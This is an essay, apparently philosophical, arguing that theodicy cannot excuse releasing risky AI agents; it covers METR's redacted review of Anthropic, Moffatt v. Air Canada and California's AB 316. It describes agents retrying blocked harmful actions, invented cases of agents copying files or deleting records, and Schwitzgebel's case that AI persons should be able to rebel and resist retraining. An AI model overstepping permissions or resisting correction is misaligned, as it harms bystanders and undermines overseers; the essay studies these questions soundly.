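Luck replies that if we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, then we should not want God to exist either, since each of Sparrow's reasons applies at least as well to God. He looks for a difference that would exempt God from the argument, finds none, and so questions the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, rich and corrupt, decides to attack every other civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that could never act against our interests would let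 the attacks happen, while one that could overrule us would prevent them. Most people would prefer the second AI, even though it dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to.

I find this convincing as an answer to the claim that domination is always the worst outcome. But it doesn't show that domination is just, or help us recognise the right sort of dominator before it is too late to object. Luck admits having little confidence that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort.

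Both papers liken the AI to God, but the argument also applies to developers. Luck can accept God's power because God would use it only when that was right. An AI company can't offer this assurance, so it needs outside checks. Its advantage over God is that outsiders can check it. Customers can leave, courts can award damages and legislatures can pass laws. But people who aren't customers, such as someone whose computer an agent has broken into, don't have the option of leaving.

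Some existing checks also depend on the company's consent. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Two months later, the UK's AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release. Pettit would say that an inspection a company can refuse offers little protection, even when the company agrees to it, because relying on that agreement is too much like having a considerate master.

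### Reasons that outsiders cannot see

The appeal to reasons that only God can know is called sceptical theism. Its defenders argue that our failure to find a reason for some evil does not count against God. A beginner who sees no point in a chess grandmaster's queen sacrifice has learned almost nothing about whether it has one. The gap between God's understanding and ours is far wider, so we should not expect to see God's reasons even if they are excellent.

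Let *R* be the claim that a good reason exists and *N* the fact that we have looked for one and failed to find it. If no good reason exists, we are certain not to find one, so by Bayes' theorem our failure multiplies the odds in favour of *R* by P(*N* | *R*), the probability that we would fail even if there were a good reason.

Sceptical theists say that if God had a good reason, the probability that we would fail to see it is close to 1, so failing to see one hardly changes the odds that it exists. For an ordinary company decision that anybody can examine, that probability might be 0.2. Someone who began with even odds that the company had a good reason, then looked and found none, would end with odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%.

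Suppose the company keeps its evidence secret. We would probably fail to find a good reason whether or not there was one, so P(*N* | *R*) rises towards 1 again. Secrecy prevents the drop to 17%, but it can't raise the probability that there was a good reason above the 50% we began with. Believers who begin nearly certain that God is good remain so, but Philo's argument implies that the public can't begin nearly certain that a company is good. If people applied sceptical theism to companies anyway, no accident could count against one, because there might always be a reason that outsiders had failed to grasp.

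God and a company also differ in why their reasons are hidden. The human mind is too limited to understand God's reasons, and nobody can change that. A company's reasons are worked out by people, so other people can understand them if the company discloses them.

Anthropic recently let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spend eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its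 models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version gives METR's conclusion but says that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing parts.

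The remaining evidence was mainly a measure of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. A reader with only these numbers could not tell whether the rate had risen slightly or nearly tripled. METR's staff saw more evidence, but they and Anthropic's own researchers were still unsure how to interpret much of it. So the hidden evidence differed from God's reasons, which are supposed to form a complete explanation that would satisfy everyone who saw it.

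The arrangement did show that outsiders could find fault. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above 2 was plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

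Outsiders can review an AI developer's reasons and find them inadequate, but a sceptical theist can't imagine anyone doing this with God's reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a survey it relied on.

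Anthropic has a fair argument for the redactions. It says they removed information that could accelerate other AI developers, and a company that wants AI to advance more slowly would be foolish to publish that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for having the report at all. He praised the company for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress should ask to see the full version.

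A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked for an unredacted copy of the report, in a letter its chair, Liam Byrne, sent to Anthropic on November 27. White refused on December 4, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. The danger of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from legislators who have offered not to publish it. Committees sometimes leak, but the two sides could reduce that risk, for instance by having members read the report in a closed room and leave without a copy.

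## Using the free-will defence to justify releasing a risky AI agent

A developer that lacks God's knowledge, power, goodness and authority can still shift attention to the agent by arguing that the agent chose to do the harm, that the freedom to choose is valuable, and that nobody can have this freedom without sometimes misusing it. The release argument depends heavily on this step, because without a valuable freedom the developer would have nothing to weigh against the harm.

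Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, asks whether we could justify AI systems' autonomy despite the harm it causes, much as the free-will defence does for human freedom. Aslantatar also asks whether such harm is moral evil, for which the designers are responsible, or more like natural evil, such as unintended storm damage, and presents a third category, artificial evil, which has elements of both.

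How the harm is classified affects whether the free-will defence can help a developer. If the harm is the developer's own moral evil, it came from the developer's freedom, and the agent's autonomy is irrelevant. If it is natural evil, a defence based on free choice doesn't obviously cover it. The defence can help only if the agent itself chose the harm and its ability to make such choices is worth protecting even when other people are harmed.

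### What people who want faster AI actually argue

The best-known advocates of rapid AI development mostly use other arguments. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that AI systems will inevitably become more intelligent and powerful than people, and that humanity should prepare for them as its successors instead of resisting. He sees them as something like humanity's offspring, which is close to the creator analogy. But his case rests on the claims that their rise is inevitable and that intelligence is valuable. It would be just as strong if the successors could never do wrong, whereas the free-will defence would then have no wrongdoing to explain.

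Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, tend to argue from consequences. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. If that is true of a particular system, there is a serious reason to release the system early. But that reason depends on the good the system would do for people, so Andreessen doesn't need to claim that its freedom to harm them has any value.

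Some philosophers argue that AI agents have free will. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) attributes "functional" free will to agents that combine a language model with a memory and the means to plan and act. Such an agent can set its own goals, break them into steps and change tactics when something goes wrong. Martela's two examples are Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. He thinks we have to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict their behaviour (Aalto University, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*).

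Martela adds that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, although he says that free will is not enough for responsibility. But he concludes that the more freedom an AI has, the more it needs a moral compass from the start, and that developers should know enough moral philosophy to provide one, which gives them more work to do before a release.

The release argument is mainly a test case, assembled from claims that different people have made for different purposes. It is still worth testing because a company could easily say "it acted on its own" after an accident.

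### A possible reason is not enough to act on

Even if AI agents were free in whatever way people are, Plantinga's defence would offer only a possible reason for releasing a risky one, which is not enough to justify the release.

In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993), the philosopher David Lewis shows how easy it is to find a possible reason by making up a defence of his own. Perhaps we are partly wrong about what is good, and the best things in life include malice, torture and despair as well as love and joy. God gives everyone some of these good things, so one person gets joy and knowledge while another gets torture and despair. Lewis says this is neither true nor plausible, but he thinks it is possible, which is all a defence needs. A hospital that approved a drug trial for a merely possible reason, such as that pain might be good for the patients, would lose its licence.

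Lewis was more interested in what he called tentative theodicy, which looks for explanations that a Christian could find at least somewhat believable. Someone who succeeds goes from having no idea why God allows evil to being undecided between several "not-too-unbelievable hypotheses". This is progress for a believer, who is trying to understand what God has already done. But if a company's safety team could offer only several such hypotheses about why a release might be acceptable, the directors would have good grounds to ask the team to find out which was true before approving the release.

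A believer also has to take existing evil as given, since no explanation will undo it. A developer deciding whether to release an agent is weighing harm that hasn't happened yet, and can still prevent much of it.

### What kind of freedom an AI agent could have

Martela's test for free will comes from Daniel Dennett and Christian List. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets out three conditions. The system must act towards goals, on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it. And its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't.

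To find out whether an AI system meets the conditions for free will, List suggests asking whether we can explain its behaviour well by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity is real. A system can pass this test even if its program is deterministic and its behaviour is predictable. Martela similarly says in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that having real alternatives doesn't require escaping cause and effect.

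This is a reasonable account of free will, but it does not support the release argument, because the free-will defence needs choices that prior causes do not determine. Lewis does not believe that freedom requires such choices, but he sets out what he considers the best argument that it does. The argument relies on the principle that if some facts together guarantee a result, and you never had any choice about those facts, then you never had any choice about the result. Suppose that the state of the world before your birth, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will tell a lie next Tuesday. You had no choice about either, so by this principle you have no choice about the lie.

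The principle applies easily to an AI agent. The agent's weights, its input, the program that runs it and any random numbers the program draws together fix what it does, and the agent had no choice about them at the start. Its later inputs may include its own earlier outputs, but the same things fixed those too. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to say that the agent isn't free. Truly random numbers would not make it free, since it would have no control over them.

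Someone who rejects the principle can still say that the agent is free, but the release argument then faces the compatibilists' objection that a maker could have made creatures that freely do right. Training an agent never to want to steal would leave intact the free will that List describes, just as raising a daughter to be honest doesn't make her less free. Developers can't yet train agents this reliably, but the agent's freedom isn't what prevents them.

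Lewis mentions a reply to this objection from the philosopher John Bishop, who suggests that God might have to intervene constantly in people's lives to keep everyone good. This could spoil the loving relationship between God and human beings even if it left them free. The reply depends on the value of a relationship between independent parties. People may one day have such relationships with AI systems, but a company that rents out an agent to process invoices could not plausibly claim that closer supervision would spoil one.

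We also can't infer how much an agent's freedom is worth from the fact that it has functional free will. The Spitenik drone meets all three conditions. We might predict its movements best by supposing it chooses between targets, but nobody thinks a village should accept the danger so that the drone can go on choosing.

Plantinga's significant freedom requires the ability to do moral wrong, and it is also unclear whether an AI agent has that ability. A bear that attacks a camper does terrible harm without doing wrong. The same may be true of an AI agent, even if it plans far better than a bear.

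### Freedom to choose and freedom to succeed

Even if an agent had a freedom worth protecting, the developer would still have to show that this freedom requires the harm to occur. In "The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence" (1978), the philosopher Steven Boër denied that human freedom requires harm. According to *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982), he thought that God could leave people free to choose evil and then use "coincidence miracles" to stop them from carrying it out. For example, when a man pulls the trigger to shoot his neighbour, the gun might jam. The neighbour would be unhurt, although the man chose as freely as any murderer.

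Lewis makes the same point by imagining that God had put Stalin in a playpen. Whatever Stalin freely decided to do, God would have made sure that nobody was harmed. Stalin need not have known about this, and his decisions could have been just as wicked. By Plantinga's definition, he would have had as much significant freedom as he actually had, because he could still have acted wrongly.

Lewis thinks a believer can answer this. Stalin's choices were significant partly because millions of lives depended on them, and his freedom would have mattered much less in a playpen, where nothing depended on it. But Lewis then imagines a prisoner in one of Stalin's labour camps who prays for rescue. God replies that he won't rescue the prisoner, because that would have made Stalin's freedom to choose between good and evil less significant. Lewis calls this uncomfortable and says he is "of two minds" about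 whether it is monstrous.

He then asks why humans shouldn't leave victims unprotected, as God does. One answer is that we have to consider how to use our own freedom, and we can use it to help. Another, which he credits to Bishop, is that human protection is unreliable. If God protected everybody, the wrongdoer would be in a perfect playpen. When ordinary people do their best, the playpen has many holes, so the wrongdoer's choices still matter.

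Lewis thinks both answers succeed, but they leave him with a question he can't answer. When we stop an attacker, we don't seem to give any weight to the fact that we are making his choice less significant. A police officer who catches a man breaking into a house doesn't regret that the man's decision to burgle it will now have fewer consequences. If that loss of significance counts for nothing in human decisions, a developer can't count it in favour of letting an agent do harm.

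An AI agent would lose little freedom if its developer limited its permissions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks, and in 100 of them it tries to do something harmful, such as copying a stranger's private files. Without limits, all 100 attempts succeed. The developer then prevents the agent from opening files or moving money without authorisation, which blocks 95 of the 100 attempts.

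| Outcome in the invented example | No limits | Permission limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choices to attempt harm | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful attempts that succeed | 100 | 5 |

The agent has made every choice it would have made without the limits. If the value lies in choosing freely, the developer has prevented 95 harms and lost none of that value. To defend a release without limits, the developer would have to argue that allowing those 95 harms makes the agent's freedom more valuable. Lewis's point about high stakes is the best support for that argument. But even with the limits, five attempts succeed and the agent can do much good in its other tasks, so a lot still depends on its choices.

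The example assumes that the agent tries only once in each task. Suppose instead that it keeps trying when the limits stop it, up to ten times in total, and that each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so about 40 of the 100 tasks would end in harm. Real agents sometimes look for a way round an obstacle, so the developer would be wise to pause a task after the first blocked attempt and have a person look at it. This would take some later choices away from the agent, but only in 95 tasks out of a million, and only after it had tried to do something harmful.

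Developers can also vary the limits from one task to another. Lewis discusses a similar policy he calls selective freedom, in which God would leave people free only when he knew they would not do wrong. Someone might object that God would be deceiving people who thought they were always free, or treating people unequally. Lewis replies that God could tell people about the policy, and that the occasions differ because the person would do wrong on some of them.

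A harder objection is that if God leaves me free only because he infallibly knows I will behave well, it is unclear whether I could have behaved badly, and so whether I was free at all. Lewis thinks this dispute will probably end in deadlock. The dispute doesn't arise for developers, because their forecasts are often wrong. A developer can give an agent wide permissions for sorting photographs and narrow ones for handling money, and the agent may still behave unexpectedly in either job.

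### The people who bear the harm

Augustine praised the runaway horse as better than a stone, but Lewis asks us to think also of "the victims beneath the horse's hooves". Victims are a problem for any free-will theodicy, but a much worse one for an AI developer.

On the usual account, God gives freedom to human beings in general. The victim of a theft has the same freedom that the thief misused, and she can use it to be generous or cruel, form friendships and raise children. If this freedom is as valuable as the theodicy claims, she has received a share of the good that is meant to justify her loss. The account fits infants and animals badly, which is one reason it is incomplete even as an explanation of God's conduct. It doesn't fit the victim of an AI agent's theft at all. This victim loses her savings, the company receives the revenue, and the agent's freedom benefits only the agent, if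 it benefits anyone.

The stranger did not agree to this. Nobody agreed to be born into a world with murderers either, as a defender of the analogy could point out, but God could not have asked people for their consent before they existed. The people an AI agent puts at risk already exist, and many would say no. A company can't ask everyone on Earth, but it can offer the agent first to customers who understand the risk and keep it away from other people's accounts and computers.

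The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim-centred constraint on theodicies. Some philosophers think a good God would not allow someone to suffer terribly merely for other people's benefit, so the victim must also gain something important. Swinburne answers that being of use is itself a good. On his view, even the victims of the slave trade received this good, perhaps by giving others an opportunity to respond well. Critics find this implausible, particularly because the victims did not volunteer. The argument would sound even worse coming from a company, because someone whose business failed after an agent deleted its records would not feel better for being told they had been of use to the agent's freedom.

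Because developers can't foresee everything their agents will do, a release is also a gamble with other people's property and safety. Lewis considers the idea that God is an unlucky gambler who took a chance on human freedom and lost. He points out that orthodox believers can't accept this, because they believe God knows in advance how his choice will turn out. If God were going to regret the choice, he would make a different one, whereas an ordinary gambler finds out that he has lost when it is too late to change his mind.

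A developer that releases a risky agent is gambling at first. But if it runs the agent as a hosted service, it can still restrict the agent or switch it off after the first reports of harm, when it knows more about the results of the release. If it carries on regardless, it is making a new decision and can no longer say it was simply unlucky.

### Making it up to the victims

Many believers think God's dealings with a victim continue after death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marilyn Adams suggested that even horrendous suffering could gain meaning as part of a person's relationship with God. A Christian might understand Christ's suffering better through her own, or even mystically share in it. Other writers emphasise the endless joy of heaven, which would make the worst life on Earth seem very short.

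Adams's idea goes further than payment, because the suffering itself becomes part of something the victim can value. A company can't do this. It can apologise and pay for a new roof or medical treatment, but a man who loses a leg because an agent tampered with a machine does not gain a closer relationship with the developer that gives his loss meaning.

In any case, compensation would not be enough, even from God. A theodicy also has to give a reason for permitting the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a violent parent who later buys the child toys, which don't justify the violence. Heaven would be an incomparably greater gift, but if two people both reach it and only one of them suffered a brutal assault on Earth, we can still ask why God allowed that assault.

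AI developers face the same demand. Setting money aside for victims is decent and useful, especially if the money is protected should the developer go bankrupt. But the developer still needs a reason for exposing them to the harm, just as an insured driver still has to stop at red lights.

### Developers are among the free creatures

In the free-will defence, God is the maker and human beings are the free creatures. AI developers are human beings, so they are among the free creatures. Their decision to release an agent is one of the free and morally significant actions that God is supposed to permit.

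The free-will defence explains why God might allow people to do wrong, but it doesn't make the wrong permissible for them. If it did, there would be no moral evil left to explain. If a burglar told a court that God allows burglary for the sake of freedom, the judge might agree but would still send him to prison. A developer that uses the defence to justify releasing a risky AI agent makes the same mistake as the burglar, because it treats God's reason for not stopping an action as a reason for a human to perform it.

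*The Omission Theodicy* extends creatures' responsibility to harm they fail to prevent. It tries to explain apparently natural evils, including animal suffering before people existed, by supposing that powerful free creatures neglected their duties. In one version, God put angels in charge of the Earth to steer evolution away from its cruellest results, and they abandoned the job. In another, an advanced alien civilisation realises that life on other planets will probably suffer terribly and plans to prevent it. Most of the aliens dismiss the concern as far-fetched or object to the cost, and the plan fails.

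The theory is admittedly speculative, but the moral judgment it relies on is familiar. The angels and aliens are to blame for suffering from parasites and earthquakes, even though they didn't create them, because they could have prevented the suffering and failed to, like negligent parents or government officials. The same judgment is a problem for any developer that wants to classify its agent's behaviour as natural evil. Even if the harm resembles a flood, the developer has to answer for it, as would people whose job was to maintain the dam.

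Religious leaders have also held humans responsible for AI. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* discusses Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, in which the pope writes that humanity faces "a pivotal choice" about AI. He thinks AI is not inherently evil but cannot be morally neutral either, and that people must choose a path that protects them from its dangers.

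### If the agent is a person

All this assumes that an AI agent's freedom has little or no value of its own. Some future AI systems might be persons, with experiences and interests that matter as much as ours. We would then have a moral reason not to restrict them, and a defender of the release argument could fairly object that we had ignored it.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) makes the best case for taking this drawback seriously. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that no AI system with humanlike moral standing should be either, because persons should be able to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, which a safe and aligned system could not do.

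Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an artificial friend who wants nothing except to serve the child who owns her, and she ends up in a junkyard, still content. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be an atrocity to build her, however happy she was, because her makers gave her a person's intelligence without the capacity to see that she matters as much as the child. He contrasts her with a soldier who has proper self-respect and might throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life. The soldier would be making a mistake if he died to save the child's left hand, but people who want AI to be perfectly safe want it to make that sacrifice too.

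Schwitzgebel also compares the duties of AI makers to those of parents to their children and gods to their creations. He says wise parents hope their children will be able to see past the parents' limitations and even act against the parents' interests when that is best. This view is much closer to the release argument than anything in Sutton or Andreessen.

If Schwitzgebel is right, many things developers now do routinely could wrong an AI person. Deleting it might be like killing it, and retraining it to enjoy its work might be like brainwashing. But this doesn't settle which freedoms its makers would owe it.

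Most of the freedoms he describes are freedoms to refuse. An AI person could leave a bad job, reconsider the values it was taught, and insist on its turn with a library book that a human also wanted. If its makers treated it badly enough, it could resist them, perhaps violently. None of these freedoms includes a right to harm people who have done nothing to it. Similarly, a woman whose employer exploits her may strike or resign, but her mistreatment doesn't entitle her to empty a stranger's bank account.

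Personhood is also compatible with limits on access. A bank clerk needs a second signature for a large transfer, and pharmacists keep dangerous drugs in locked cupboards that most of their staff can't open, but these rules don't make anyone a slave. Schwitzgebel objects to what Klara's makers did to her desires, and permission limits don't change an agent's desires. His argument therefore counts more against some kinds of alignment training than against the limits in the invented example. Training an AI person not to steal would be much like an ordinary upbringing, but training it to always put its own interests last would make it like Klara.

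In earlier work with Mara Garza, Schwitzgebel argued that AI persons should have something like a childhood, a long period to explore their values and perhaps reject the ones their makers prefer. A developer could provide this without giving the agent access to strangers' computers. Human children get their freedom in stages, and even permissive parents expect them to pass a test before driving on public roads.

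Developers also have a reason to be more cautious about releasing an AI person than a tool. *Why care about AI personhood* supposes that future AI systems will be self-aware persons who reflect on their goals, their values and their position in the world. An agent that reflects on these things may change its mind. Earlier tests would then be less useful for predicting its behaviour, even though the change could well be for the better.

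Schwitzgebel advises against designing a safe and aligned AI system unless we know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. He does not conclude that developers should create AI persons and release them. Developers can follow his advice by building systems that clearly aren't persons, or by not building the doubtful ones. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as if humanity's survival depended on creating a single safe and aligned AI person. On his view, developers make the main decision before release, when they choose what to build.

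Pruss (2026) makes an argument that would rule out creating an AI person at all. He argues that people make artefacts to serve their own purposes, and that making a person to serve our purposes is wrong because it treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if our purpose is for the AI to live its own free life, because we would still be imposing a purpose on it. On this view, a developer that claimed to have made an agent and set it free for its own sake would be admitting to a wrong it committed before the release. Christians who accept the argument presumably have to say that God may give people a purpose in a way that humans may not, in which case the analogy between God and AI developers already fails at the act of creation.

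If a developer already has an agent that may be a person, it could do a lot for the agent without releasing it unrestricted. It could let the agent refuse tasks and complain to someone outside the company. It could also explain each serious restriction, review it on a fixed date, and widen the agent's permissions as evidence of good conduct built up. In the invented example, the developer should still block the 95 attempts, because no person has a right to copy a stranger's private files. But it would owe the agent a hearing before deleting or retraining it for trying.

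## How courts and legislators treat the claim that the AI acted on its own

A company can argue in court, without mentioning God or free will, that its AI acted on its own and that the company should therefore not have to pay for the harm. The best-known case involving a similar defense is a Canadian dispute over a few hundred dollars. California has since passed a law against arguing that the AI acted on its own.

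### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it did not consider such requests after the journey.

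Moffatt paid $794.98 (Canadian) to fly to Toronto and $845.38 to fly back. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for it on November 17, well within the 90 days, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

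The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. On negligence, Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

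Damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. The tribunal put this at $650.88 and added $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. It seems to have made two errors, each costing Moffatt $10. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the outward flight at the reduced fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

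### What the airline actually argued

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of the airline's argument, but people often attribute it to Air Canada. A BBC report did so, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes that report.

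The airline's actual argument was broader, because it also covered human staff. A booking clerk is a separate legal person who makes her own decisions, yet her employer is generally responsible for what she tells customers as part of her job. So Air Canada would have gained little by proving that its chatbot was a person. Rivers reasoned more simply that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

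A post on Barry Sookman's technology law blog lists older cases with similar results. In 1972 an American court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A British Columbia judge wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". But the American court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. This is not true of a modern AI model, whose weights come from training, so a defendant could argue that the old cases don't apply.

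The Moffatt decision is of little use against that argument. According to an article that Sookman cites, Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not consider how much testing would have been enough. A company that brought its test records might have a better defence. The decision also does not bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

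### California's AB 316

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Because the section covers users as well as developers, a hospital can't avoid liability by arguing that its diagnostic system acted on its own. The section has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Assembly approved the final version of the bill that created it, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

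The section keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets the defendant show that someone else was partly to blame, which lawyers call comparative fault. Suppose an agent deletes a supplier's records while processing invoices, and the supplier sues the agent's developer for $200,000.

| What the developer argues in this invented case | Does section 1714.46 allow the argument? |
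|---|---|
| The agent decided on its own to delete the records | No |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the records | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| A careful developer could not have foreseen a deletion of this kind | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The supplier ignored two warnings to keep a backup | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |

The developer still has to persuade the court. If the court found the supplier 30% to blame, the supplier would receive $140,000.

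According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defense that AB 316 forbids, that the AI acted on its own. The bill's supporters wanted to rule out the defense before it succeeded. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the sponsors, said that the public could not wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories in court. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

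TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, although they said they understood its purpose. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified how the bill affected other defences and evidence. The final law allows evidence on the three subjects the opponents had named.

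This was a reasonable change, but it may still let developers use part of the excuse. "The agent acted on its own" and "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do" can describe the same event, and a competent defense lawyer will choose the second. Still, the second plea is much better for the victim, because it makes the developer's conduct relevant, which the first would not have done. The victim's lawyers can ask what the company tested, which warnings it had and what other developers knew at the time.

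AB 316 also doesn't help a plaintiff prove a case, as one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, has said. Even though the developer in the example can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own, the supplier gets nothing unless it can show that the developer was careless or that some other ground of liability applies.

### An agent can be autonomous while its maker is answerable

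California's legal definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The law thus recognises that a system may act with some independence, but bars the defendant from using this as a defence.

This is not contradictory, because who did something and who has to answer for it are different questions that sometimes have different answers. A dog decides for itself whether to bite a visitor, but under another section of California's Civil Code the owner generally has to pay for the bite, even if the dog had never shown signs of being dangerous. In the release argument, the agent's choice is a reason to let the developer off, which confuses the two questions.

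The comparison with employees leaves a gap that a developer might try to use. An employer is generally liable only for what employees do in the course of their work. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master would not be liable for a servant who had gone on "a frolic of his own". If courts treated AI agents like employees, a company could argue that an agent which broke into a stranger's computer had gone on a frolic. Accepting that argument would excuse companies in just the cases where their control had failed most badly. Treating the agent as a product or a tool avoids this problem.

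### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested going much further in the other direction. Its resolution on robotics, which opens by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage by robots, including, in the long term, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused.

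A company is already a legal person, able to own property and be sued, though nobody thinks it has a mind. The resolution also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, so an injured person might collect from the robot's insurance without having to find out which programmer, manufacturer or owner made the mistake.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but thought this would help people avoid liability. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. Because the council was a separate legal person, the English courts held that its creditors could not make the member governments pay.

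A developer could do the same thing on purpose. Suppose it registers an agent as an electronic person with $1 million of insurance, and the agent does $50 million of damage. The victims can sue the agent and win, but they collect only 2% of their losses. Requiring $50 million of insurance would fix this example, but someone would have to set the right figure for every agent in advance. The agent also can't fear prison or care about its reputation, so making it liable would not make anyone more careful unless the people who built it bore the cost.

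In 2020 the Parliament changed course and said that AI systems have no legal personality. Five years later, a California Senate committee's analysis quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned against developments that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does.

The moral status of an AI system is a separate matter from liability. If a future agent deserved protection from cruelty, a legislature could protect it without making it the only party an injured stranger could sue.

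### The SAFE AI Act draft

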